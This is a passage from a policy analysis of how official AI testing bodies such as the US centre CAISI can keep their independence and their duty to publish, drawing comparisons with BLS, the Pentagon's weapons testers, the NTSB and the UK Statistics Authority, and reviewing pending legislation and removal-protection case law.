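On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official US employment figures, cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump called the new figures "RIGGED", without offering evidence, and fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) points out that the commissioner has no part in producing the estimates and doesn't see them until shortly before their release.

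BLS kept publishing, so the case is a better guide to how suspected tampering affects trust than to how a publication halt does. The day before the dismissal, a group of statistics specialists published an interim report that expressed confidence in federal data and found no sign of political meddling. They then amended it to warn that the president's actions "undermine trust in the future", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The dismissal hadn't made the existing figures less accurate, but it gave the specialists more reason to worry about later ones.

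The public reaction is harder to measure. NORC has tracked trust in federal statistics since June 2025, and the think tank Brookings and the American Statistical Association have reported its results. YouGov asked about trust in federal economic data in March 2025 and again from 1 to 4 August. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) compares 2024 with the summer of 2026.

| Question | Before the dismissal | Afterwards |
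|---|---|---|
| Tend to trust federal statistics (NORC) | 57% in June 2025 | 52% in September 2025, 50% in February 2026, 51% in September 2026 |
| Think federal statistics are generally accurate (NORC) | 40% in June 2025 | 32% in September 2025 |
| Trust federal economic data (YouGov) | About 50% in March 2025 | 42% in early August 2025 |
| High trust in federal information about jobs and unemployment (AP-NORC) | 25% in 2024 | 15% in summer 2026 |

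All four measures fell, but the falls don't show how much the dismissal contributed. YouGov began its August interviews on the day of the dismissal, and trust may have dropped at any time since March. NORC's monthly samples in 2025 had between 1,036 and 1,163 people and a response rate of around 3%, according to the American Statistical Association (2026). In samples that small, a five-point change is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce. The eight-point fall in perceived accuracy is less likely to be due to chance.

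AP-NORC's results are the best reason to doubt that the dismissal explains much of the decline. Trust in federal information about jobs fell by ten points in two years, but it fell just as much for health care and abortion, which BLS has nothing to do with, and by nine points for the environment and elections. SSRS (2026), another polling company, surveyed 1,030 adults in March 2026 and found that confidence in state governments had also declined since 2025. The dismissal may have added to a general loss of trust, but the polls can't separate its effect from that of other events.

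Many people had no view on the firing itself. About a week afterwards, YouGov showed respondents Trump's explanation, and 36% called the firing unjustified, 18% called it justified and 46% were unsure, according to YouGov's summary. If the removal of the official behind the monthly jobs figures left almost half of respondents undecided, most people probably didn't notice a publishing ban at a small technical centre.

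People who work with the data reacted differently. About 80% of those who had used federal statistics trusted them, and Brookings reports that this share stayed fairly constant. In the week after the firing, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says he doesn't trust the jobs data* (2025) reported that Wall Street and economists still relied on the figures, and that rigging them would be difficult. The 80% doesn't prove that familiarity creates trust, because people who already trust statistics are more likely to use them. But these users were better placed to judge the figures than most of the public.

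*The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm from the episode using an index that counts newspaper articles about economic policy uncertainty. The index averaged 251 in the week before the firing and 378 in the week that began with it, a rise of 50%.

Other news contributed to that rise, including the large revisions and the resignation of a Federal Reserve governor on the same day. Bloom and colleagues first removed the part they could attribute to the revisions. They then attributed 18.6% of the remaining rise to McEntarfer's dismissal, because that share of the articles mentioning uncertainty also named her or BLS. This left an increase of 9%. Using earlier research on how uncertainty affects the economy, they estimated the loss at about $20 billion, or around $25 for every dollar in the bureau's annual budget.

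The sum shouldn't be taken too literally. The index measures news coverage, and the firing was on front pages for days, so the index would have risen even if no reader had lost faith in the data. The calculation also applies an estimate for industrial production to the whole economy, although industry usually reacts more sharply to shocks. Bloom and colleagues note that markets kept trading on BLS figures. Their work still makes it plausible that doubts about a public information source cost far more than the source does, even if most of its users keep relying on it.

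CAISI has fewer of the protections that helped BLS keep its users. BLS publishes every month using publicly known methods, and economists can compare its figures with private data on hiring and pay. CAISI publishes irregularly, changes its tests as models improve, and examines some models that only the developer and the government can use. If people began to suspect that officials were altering its reports, specialists would have much less evidence to counter that suspicion.

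### Does openness make people trust more?

Research on government transparency doesn't show that publishing more always raises trust. Cucciniello, Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen reviewed the field in *25 Years of Transparency Research* (2017) and found good evidence that openness encourages public participation, improves financial management and reduces corruption, but weaker evidence that it increases trust.

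*The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (2013), by Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, reports parallel experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea. Transparency had little effect on trust in either country and sometimes reduced it, particularly in South Korea. One likely reason is that people who see how a government works also see its mistakes, delays and compromises.

Whether disclosure builds trust depends partly on what a testing body discloses. Buell, Porter and Norton, in *Surfacing the Submerged State* (2021), found that people trusted government more when they could see the work it was doing for them, such as repairing streets. Unlike a street repair, which is easy to understand and clearly helpful, a report that a popular chatbot failed a safety test is hard to interpret and not reassuring. It could reduce trust in the model, the developer and the government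 that allowed the release.

The public might also mistake honest uncertainty for incompetence. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), which included an experiment on the BBC News website. Telling people about uncertainty reduced their trust in the numbers and the source only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. This is encouraging for testers, who often have to report wide ranges, such as a model's success rate being between 2% and 40%.

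None of these studies involved AI testing, and most measured reactions to a single piece of information. They don't show what happens over years, when people can learn whether a body publishes bad news as readily as good. Still, their findings make it risky to defend publication by arguing that it will make CAISI popular. The better argument is that publication lets people correct their beliefs, in either direction.

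### Trust and trustworthiness

A testing body is trustworthy if its statements are honest and its methods are sound. People can still distrust a body that meets this standard or trust one that doesn't.

About three in ten respondents to Verasight's poll preferred the government's judgement of a disputed model to Anthropic's, although CAISI had published no results for it. They may have been right, but they can't have based their choice on the government's tests, so they may have trusted too easily. A tester that issued only favourable reports might do very well in such a poll until something went wrong.

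The labour statistics case shows how people can lose trust in a body that still deserves it. BLS employees insisted in a statement that their data remained reliable and that they worked by "law and statistical practice", not "partisan whim". NPR (2025) reported that they left the statement unsigned because they feared reprisals. Their fear is a reason for some concern about the future, since employees who can't safely sign a statement may also hesitate to report interference. It isn't evidence that anyone had tampered with the figures.

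Openness can also make a testing body less trusted even as it makes the body more deserving of trust. When UK AISI admitted that its agents had acted against real people for days without live monitoring, some readers must have thought less of its competence. But the admission was also evidence that the institute would publish findings that embarrassed it, and readers of its next report have good reason to consider that.

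The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. The invented example supports her view in the case of total silence, which leaves people ignorant but doesn't give them false beliefs. Selective silence in the example is more worrying, because officials who withhold only bad results can deceive people without writing anything false.

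A pollster could find out whether people trust CAISI by naming it in surveys before and after it resumed publishing. To find out whether it deserves that trust, researchers would have to repeat its tests on released models, compare its earlier verdicts with flaws discovered later, and check whether its published reports match what its staff originally wrote. The last check requires internal drafts, which only an inspector, a court or Congress is likely to get.

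## How have other official testers kept or lost their independence?

CAISI had almost no legal protection when officials told it to stop publishing. Other official bodies that report unwelcome findings have had more protection, and recent events have tested how well it works. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office has a legal duty to publish. NIST, including CAISI, worked under a departmental policy that banned political interference in science. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents from outside the Department of Transportation, and the UK Statistics Authority oversees official figures independently of ministers.

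### The Pentagon's weapons testers

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is known as DOT&E, assesses whether weapons are ready for combat before the military buys them in bulk. Congress created the post in 1983, after scandals such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, which makes it harder for a military service to hide a bad test result for a weapon it wants.

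One law requires an annual report to Congress, including a public version. Another requires the Pentagon to post its required reports to Congress on a public website, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. In early 2022, the office had already reduced what it made public by moving many details of weapons' performance into a restricted edition, Breaking Defense reported at the time.

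Neither law fixed the size of the office. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut its staff by about 74% and its budget by almost 80%. In his memorandum he promised savings of more than $300 million a year. He said a comprehensive internal review supported the cuts, but by May 2026 the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify them. An earlier letter from Senator Warren's office cites press reports that the cuts were retaliation for the testing office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the president's planned missile-defence system. No public document confirms that motive.

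A table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists 89 civilian posts at the testing office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, so the office has regained some of its staff. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, who also cite GAO, put the starting figure at 126, perhaps because theirs includes posts that the table leaves out.

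The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. The cuts don't explain every removal. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) mentions programmes the Pentagon had cancelled or merged, and internal decisions that a programme no longer needed oversight. But the remaining staff told GAO they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know. For about two months they also lacked access to the main database of test results, because Hegseth's order had ended the support contract with the non-profit institute that ran it.

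The office also lost its senior civilian deputies. They had kept it running through changes of administration, and their rank had put it on a more equal footing with the military leaders whose weapons it judged. An office can lose much of its influence this way even if its legal powers stay the same.

Despite all this, the office at first kept to its duty to publish. DOT&E (2026) sent its annual report to Congress on 13 March 2026, and the opening page of the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) cites the law that requires it. Then, on 30 July, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website.

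The Pentagon called the removal of the reports "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". An official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of the US military's vulnerabilities, according to Military Times. An official also told Responsible Statecraft that the reports were now on a secure network, where authorised personnel can read them with a military access card.

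Warren and Norcross replied in a letter of 12 August, which Senator Warren's office (2026) released. They pointed out that all the reports were unclassified, and wrote that the removal seemed to be an attempt to withhold information the public needs to judge whether expensive weapons are safe and effective. They accepted that some findings must stay secret, but the law already provides for that by requiring an unclassified version alongside any restricted one. They asked Hegseth to restore the reports and to answer 26 questions by 26 August. He is not known to have answered publicly.

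The Pentagon's worry about AI is plausible. One report on a faulty radar may be harmless, but software that reads 25 years of reports together might find a weakness that several weapons share. Removing the links did little to prevent this, however. Any foreign government that wanted the reports had years to download them, and on 17 August POGO could still open the files at their old addresses on the Pentagon's own website. POGO has since posted copies. The next annual report is a better test of the law, because the public has no copy of it.

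Congress has also tried to repair the budget. Its defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties. Warren and Norcross say GAO's audit shows the Pentagon is not complying. But "enough" is easy to dispute, and a minimum number of staff or dollars would have been harder to evade.

### The Commerce Department's scientific integrity policy

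CAISI's researchers work under the Commerce Department's scientific integrity policy, which also applies to weather forecasters and census statisticians. The January 2025 version, issued days before Trump's second inauguration, banned political interference in their work. On 19 August 2026 the department replaced it without an announcement. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* revealed the change 12 days later.

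The table compares the two versions. The old wording comes from NPR and a comparison by the newsletter Platypus Economics, and the new wording comes from the Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026).

| Subject | January 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Bans attempts to shape or interfere in scientific work without scientific justification | No mention of political interference or inappropriate influence |
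| Suppression | Findings must not be "suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes" | Bans fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, with no rule against suppression or delay |
| Meaning of scientific integrity | Includes protection from inappropriate influence | Honesty, objectivity and transparency |
| Official in charge | A full-time career official with scientific credentials | A senior employee chosen by the secretary, who reports to the deputy secretary |
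| Record of complaints | A public annual report | Confidential reports to the official in charge twice a year |

Platypus Economics slightly overstates the case when it argues that the new policy makes political suppression permissible. The policy applies to political appointees as well as scientists, and its definition of falsification includes omitting results so that the research record is inaccurate. An appointee who deleted a bad score from a CAISI report could therefore still break the rule, but one who blocked the whole report would not have falsified anything. A scientist could argue that blocking the report violated the transparency requirement, but the old policy would have settled the matter explicitly.

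The complaints procedure has one useful safeguard, which is that the official in charge must pass complaints about people who work directly under the secretary or deputy secretary to the department's inspector general, who investigates misconduct. But the policy covers only people at the department and its partners, and the instruction to CAISI reportedly came at least partly from the White House. A complaint would therefore have had to be about whoever in the Commerce Department carried out the instruction.

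The old ban may have stopped applying even before August. In May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which put agencies back under the scientific integrity policies in place on 19 January 2021 until they issued new ones, except where a law required otherwise. The ban dated from January 2025, so it had probably lost its force a year before the publication halt. An archived copy of the department's site still showed it in January 2026, and anyone at CAISI who read it there that winter would have been misled about their protection.

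The same order might have helped CAISI by requiring agency heads to release scientific information that will clearly affect important public policies or private decisions, which seems to describe frontier-model assessments. However, policies that protect national security or confidential business information override this requirement. Agency heads can also exempt national security functions from the order entirely, and nobody can enforce the order in court.

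NIST's own *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024) forbids suppressing findings for political purposes and requires a clearance process free of censorship and unreasonable delay. It lets political appointees set research priorities but not use that power to suppress findings. Under these rules, it would be legitimate to tell CAISI to test fewer American models, but not to block it for political reasons from publishing finished results.

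It is unclear whether these rules still apply. Trump told agencies to revise or rescind policies from the period in which NIST issued these rules, and the Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025) reported that NIST was updating them. The department's new policy lets its agencies keep their own rules only if they don't conflict with the department's. On a web page last updated in August 2025, NIST still promises research free from political allegiances, but this general promise is easier to get around than a ban on suppressing findings.

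Senators sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick two letters asking him to explain the change. The first, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) on 23 September, dealt mainly with economic statistics. In the second, dated 14 October, Senator Ron Wyden named NIST among the agencies at risk and asked what review had led the department to remove the ban, requesting an answer by 9 November (Senator Wyden's office, 2026). No public reply to either letter is known, and the department didn't respond to NPR's questions.

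Federal statistical agencies have legal protections that CAISI lacks. Regulations under a 2018 law require these agencies to produce impartial figures, give them control over their methods and release dates, and mostly bar their parent departments from editing their releases. The rules cover the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, both part of the Commerce Department. CAISI is in the same department, under Secretary Lutnick, but it belongs to NIST, which is not a statistical agency.

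Even the regulations have not kept politics out. The day before the department changed its policy, the Census Bureau published an unsigned report on voting by non-citizens. NPR linked the team behind it to a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. Robert Santos, a former director, said the bureau's career experts had no part in the report. Political influence can therefore also lead an agency to publish something its own scientists wouldn't have written.

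The Scientific Integrity Act, a bill in the Senate, would make protections against interference a legal requirement. AAUW (2026), an American group that campaigns for women in education, published a letter of 17 June in which several organisations urged a hearing on the bill. Two months later, the department showed how easily it could replace a policy not backed by law.

### The accident investigators

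The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. When it opened in 1967, it was part of the new Department of Transportation and relied on the department for money and administrative support. This was awkward because the department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose air traffic controllers and safety rules could have contributed to a crash the NTSB was investigating.

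Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation with the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, which took effect in 1975. According to the act, the board must reach conclusions that may be critical of other agencies and their officials, and it can't do so properly unless it is "totally separate and independent" from them. The same reasoning applies to CAISI, which belongs to a department that promotes American technology companies.

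The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party. Members serve five-year terms, and the law lets the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. When the board sends a budget request to the White House, it must also send Congress a copy, so lawmakers can see what it asked for before anyone reduces the figure.

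The board must also publish its accident reports. The law protects certain sensitive material, such as cockpit voice recordings. The board can release relevant transcripts of these but not the audio. Because Congress has already decided what investigators must withhold, they don't have to ask a minister each time whether to keep something secret.

Like CAISI, the board has no power to regulate. It can recommend that the FAA ground an aircraft or change a rule, but the FAA may refuse. The transportation secretary must reply to recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting them. A refusal is therefore on the public record, which gives the board some influence.

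The US National Transportation Safety Board depends on industry much as AI testers do. Aircraft makers and airlines supply engineers who know the equipment, but they take no part in the board's final analysis and may not publicise information from an investigation without its approval. In 2024 the board said that Boeing had broken this rule by discussing the investigation of a panel that blew off a 737 in flight. It restricted Boeing's access to information from the investigation but continued to receive the company's help. An official tester can work closely with a manufacturer and still punish it for trying to influence the public account of an investigation.

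The members' jobs have proved less secure than the law suggests. In May 2025 Trump dismissed the board's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, a Democrat, without publicly giving any of the reasons the law allows. Brown sued. The same month, the Supreme Court let Trump keep members of two other independent boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals, even though similar laws protected them. If a member wins such a case years later, their term may already have ended.

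The board continued to publish criticism of the government. In January 2026 it gave the FAA's design of a helicopter route much of the blame for the collision of an airliner and an army helicopter that killed 67 people near Washington. This suggests that the remaining members didn't soften their findings after one member was dismissed. But they now have more reason to consider the president's reaction than Congress intended.

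### Britain's official statistics

The British Parliament passed the Statistics and Registration Service Act in 2007 because many people suspected ministers of interfering with official figures. Surveys at the time found that few people believed the figures were free of political interference. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which produces the main economic figures, had until then answered to Treasury ministers.

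The act moved it under a new board, the UK Statistics Authority, which began work in 2008. Most of the board's members come from outside government, and the board answers to Parliament directly, not through a minister. The act also requires the authority to promote and safeguard official statistics "that serve the public good". The authority writes a code of practice for producers of statistics and assesses whether they follow it.

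The code requires producers to announce release dates in advance, so many people notice if the unemployment figures don't appear when they are due. The authority can also publicly criticise ministers who misuse statistics. In 2017 its chair, David Norgrove, rebuked Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, for repeating the claim that Britain would regain control of £350 million a week by leaving the EU. The authority couldn't make Johnson withdraw the claim, but it could publish a correction.

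Under the act, ministers set the rules on who in government may see figures before publication, and in 2008 they allowed access up to 24 hours ahead. Critics feared that ministers would use the time to prepare a flattering account. In 2017 the head of the ONS ended early access to its figures, but some government departments still allow it for their own statistics.

Recent reviews have found few problems with the authority's independence but more with its performance. Denise Lievesley's independent review in 2024 was broadly favourable, though she wanted the authority to listen more to the people who use statistics and proposed a regular assembly for them. Robert Devereux's 2025 review of the ONS was much harsher. The office had suspended its main employment estimates in October 2023 because too few people were answering the survey behind them, which left the Bank of England without reliable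 labour market figures. Devereux attributed most such problems to the office's own decisions. It had pursued ambitious new projects while core surveys deteriorated, and senior managers had been reluctant to hear bad news.

Independence from ministers did not prevent any of this, and the authority's structure may have made it harder to correct, because the same board is responsible for the ONS and for the regulator that judges its statistics. A testing body that is independent of government can still need outside checks on its work.

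### How far the comparison goes

CAISI would disclose too much if it published nearly everything, as the NTSB does. Details of a model's weaknesses are much more useful to an attacker than crash reports or employment figures. A report on a worn bolt, for example, helps airlines replace it, and hardly anyone could use the report to bring down an aircraft.

Secrecy would also be harder to maintain in these other fields. People know when an aircraft has crashed and expect an explanation, but they have no such sign that an unpublished model test took place. Fixed duties to publish are therefore more important for an AI tester.

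DOT&E is the closest match to CAISI because both study weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. For decades it put sensitive details in classified reports and released general findings to the public, including the names of weapons that did badly. This is good evidence that a tester can report failures without explaining how to exploit them. But the Pentagon pays for the weapons and can insist on testing them, while CAISI has to ask companies for access to their models.

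### Which protections last

Protections written into law are the hardest to undo quietly. Hegseth could shrink the testing office with a memorandum, but he couldn't abolish its legal duty to report. When the old reports disappeared, Warren and Norcross could cite the law he appeared to be breaking. Senator Budd had no such law to cite when he asked the White House to let CAISI publish. But a law still needs someone willing to enforce it, and Warren and Norcross, as members of the minority party, can't force Hegseth to restore the web page by writing a letter.

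Control of the budget matters almost as much. DOT&E had an unusually strong legal mandate but depended on the Pentagon for its money and staff, and it lost most of both within weeks. If a tester sends its budget request straight to Congress, as the NTSB does, the officials it might embarrass can't reduce the request without Congress knowing, though the money still isn't guaranteed.

Fixed publication dates are easy to set and protect a tester's independence surprisingly well, because anyone can see that a report is late without having to prove interference. CAISI has no such dates, so nobody could point to a missed deadline when it published nothing about American models for a year and a half.

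Legal limits on dismissing officials look weaker in the United States than they did before 2025, though they had always depended partly on presidents choosing not to test them. Dismissing the labour statistics commissioner was lawful because she had no such protection, but Brown's case shows that an official who has it may still be dismissed. A requirement to state the cause publicly would at least let people challenge it, even if the official never returned.

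Without anyone's approval, a minister can remove most other protections, such as departmental policies, the rank of senior staff, links on a website and the custom of leaving scientists alone. Outsiders found both of the summer 2026 changes within two weeks, but only because journalists and watchdog groups were already watching those agencies and older copies of the documents existed elsewhere. CAISI's right to publish never had its own written policy that outsiders could compare with a later version.

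## What would protect a testing body's independence?

Several bills in Congress would give CAISI the legal basis it lacked in June 2026. The bill that has advanced furthest would probably not have prevented the publication halt, because it lets the Commerce Secretary choose the centre's director, who would decide what to publish.

### A basis in law

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would write CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, argued early in 2026 that it was unhealthy for each new administration to set up its own agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June.

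The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would stop a Commerce Secretary from closing the centre or rewriting its duties without going to Congress. The director would have to evaluate systems from American developers as well as foreign adversaries, though the bill sets no number or timetable for these evaluations. The centre would also have to publish its definition of a covered system, whereas the NSA's benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is secret.

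One clause would require the White House to include CAISI's director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. When officials took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 out of use, nobody from CAISI was reportedly in the first discussions about the two models. The clause would have given the director a right to attend, though officials could still have ignored the centre's results.

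The bill protects publication much less. The director "may" release any evaluation, at his or her discretion. A White House official who wanted to stop a report would have to persuade the director or have the director dismissed, and the bill gives the director no fixed term or protection from dismissal. If the bill had been law in June, a stubborn director could at least have replied that Congress had given the decision to the centre.

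Developers might also gain a veto over some findings, because the centre could not publish information a company had shared with it unless the company agreed. This rule is reasonable for training methods or code. But a developer could argue that an unreleased model's test score is also company information, since the centre could not have measured it unless the company had given it access to the model. Congress could prevent this dispute by stating that the centre's own results are not company information.

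The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the 2026 appropriation, but Congress would still have to provide the money in separate spending bills. Obernolte said this was too little and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The act would expire after five years, which would give companies that disliked the centre's reports a chance to lobby against renewal.

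The committee's text of the bill allows the secretary to study moving the centre out of NIST but doesn't require it, although Transformer describes the bill as calling for a study. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's task of promoting growth can conflict with safety testing. A 2025 bill would have created a separate and partly classified testing programme at the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But a move could replace one conflict of interest with another, because the Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and the War Department wants to use their models.

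A statute could also give CAISI too narrow a mission. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios supports putting the centre into law, but told Congress that the centre should focus on standards. OpenAI wants CAISI to be the government's main evaluator of frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The company's plan would also adopt several state safety laws at the federal level and then override the states' own rules. A member of Congress could support making CAISI the main evaluator without accepting the rest of the plan.

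### The larger draft and what became of it

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft would also have moved CAISI from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department and had it license private auditors, called independent verification organisations. Cybersecurity Dive reported that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to hire one.

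The extra money would have helped CAISI pay for staff and computing, but it would not have protected the centre from the White House, because CAISI would still have been under the Commerce Secretary.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft was later split into 11 bills so that each could go to the right committee. The rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Under the Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). CAISI would therefore lose the licensing role it had in the draft.

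The FRONTIER Act would also set rules for emergency restrictions on a model. The Commerce Secretary would have to find in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk and state what conditions would end the restriction. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

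Such rules would have helped Anthropic in June, when the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. But they apply only to restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, so officials might have given a different reason and used export controls anyway. The summary gives CAISI no role in the decision.

The Future of AI Innovation Act, which a bipartisan group of senators introduced in February, would also put CAISI into law, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The American AI Security Act, which two House members proposed in November, would require testing by the NSA, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

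| Bill | Main change | Last known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Puts CAISI into law with $20m a year | House Science Committee approved it in June; no House vote by mid-September |
| Great American AI Act | $100m a year for CAISI, which would license auditors | The authors split the draft into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act | Compulsory audits and rules for emergency orders | In a House committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
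| American AI Security Act | Compulsory access for the NSA before release | Introduced on 10 November; in two House committees |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Puts CAISI into law | Introduced in the Senate on 26 February |

Obernolte hoped in September to combine the House bills for a vote in December. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead with a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte.

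Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump can veto what they pass. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### Protection from dismissal

A fixed term, with removal only for a serious failing, would make it harder for an administration to dismiss a director over an unwelcome report. Under such a rule, the White House would have needed a lawful reason to remove Collin Burns after four days. The rule would not have stopped Chris Fall from resigning or filled the post he left. To keep the post filled, the law would also need to set a deadline for naming a successor and have a career deputy take over in the meantime.

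The Supreme Court's 6–3 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 has made such protection less certain. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress had protected FTC members from dismissal on the same terms as NTSB members.

The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that he can answer for how officials use it only if he can dismiss them. The FTC issues binding rules, judges cases against companies and sues them in federal court. The Court held that these are executive powers, so the limits on dismissing FTC commissioners were unconstitutional. It overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such limits.

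A centre that only tests models and reports the results is very different from the FTC. The Court declined to define the limits of executive power and noted that an earlier case had distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". CAISI's supporters could argue that testing a model with its developer's consent is investigative and informative. Opponents could reply that CAISI is part of a department under the president and makes agreements on the government's behalf.

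Congress's power to protect the director from dismissal also depends on the director's rank. American law distinguishes principal officers, who answer only to the president, from inferior officers, whom a principal officer supervises, and from ordinary employees (Bednar 2026, *Slaughter's Silence*). CAISI's director works under the head of NIST and so is an inferior officer at most. Older Supreme Court decisions let Congress limit the dismissal of inferior officers appointed by the head of a department, and the new ruling did not expressly overturn them.

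Bednar thinks the ruling is best read as covering only principal officers, but he warns that the Court wrote about the president's "subordinates", which could include people of lower rank. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) also treats the position of inferior officers as unsettled. Congress could therefore still try to protect CAISI's director and would have a reasonable argument in court, but a director could not count on winning.

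The argument would weaken if CAISI gained powers over companies, such as the power to license auditors or order developers to hand over models, because its work would then look much more like the FTC's. Congress could give those powers to another Commerce official and leave CAISI to test and report. It could also put a testing office in the legislative branch, where the GAO's auditors already work. The president would not control that office, but the office might struggle to get secret information from the NSA.

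Congress could use other measures that don't limit dismissal. The Congressional Research Service mentions Senate confirmation, which would give senators some influence over who gets the job. At CAISI, however, it could leave the director's post empty for even longer.

Another option is a board that can act only when enough members are present. This works well when the aim is to stop an agency from acting hastily, but if the law required a quorum to approve a testing body's reports, a president could stop publication by dismissing members.

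The staff need protection as well, because they would be the first to know if someone changed a finding. Bednar cites a recent survey in which only 22.5% of federal employees felt confident they could report a suspected violation of the law without retaliation. In a 2024 survey, 72% believed they could do so without fear. The surveys worded the question differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Civil service law already protects employees who report violations, but they must usually take their case first to a board whose own members may no longer have protection from dismissal.

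### A duty to publish

A duty to publish would apply to whoever held the director's job, so dismissing the director would not end it. It is also less vulnerable to constitutional challenge. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's general procedural rules for how agencies use their powers.

The law could require CAISI to publish a short summary within 45 days of the release of any model it has tested. Sensitive details would go into a classified annex for the relevant committees of Congress. An official who wanted to remove something from the summary would have to sign a written reason and set a date for reconsidering the removal. The Commerce Department's inspector general could then check whether the reason was genuine. In their letter about the Anthropic case, published by the Office of Senator Schiff, five senators asked for a similar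 format, an unclassified response with a classified annex if necessary.

Suppose CAISI tests a model in August and the developer releases it on 1 September. The summary is due by 16 October. A White House official objects that one paragraph would reveal a flaw the developer has not fixed. CAISI publishes the rest on time, states that it has withheld one finding for security reasons, and has to reconsider withholding it in November. If CAISI publishes nothing by 16 October, a journalist can report the missed deadline without an anonymous source.

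Under such a law, officials could not have lawfully halted all assessments in June while they implemented the executive order. They could have withheld particular findings, but would have had to give a reason each time. The public would also have known whether the July reports on Chinese models were exceptions to a rule.

The choice between "may" and "must" would matter in court because a judge can order an agency to carry out a definite legal duty by a certain date, but will rarely tell it how to use its discretion. H.R. 9363 gives the director only discretion, so a researcher who wanted CAISI's results on an American model would have little legal basis to sue.

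Officials could still get around a duty to publish by telling CAISI not to test a model. The law should therefore require a public list of released frontier models showing which ones CAISI has tested. Officials might also approve a summary too vague to be useful. To prevent this, the law could require a plain verdict on each claim tested and let the lead scientists say publicly if they disagree with the published version.

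The Pentagon's removal of 25 years of weapons-testing reports suggests that published summaries should also be required to stay online. H.R. 9363 has a weaker safeguard for the content of publications, which would have to follow NIST's internal review procedures only as far as the director found this practicable and appropriate.

### Access, money and conflicts of interest

The American AI Security Act, sponsored by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would stop developers from refusing a test. Developers of covered models would have to give the NSA access before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. A developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline.

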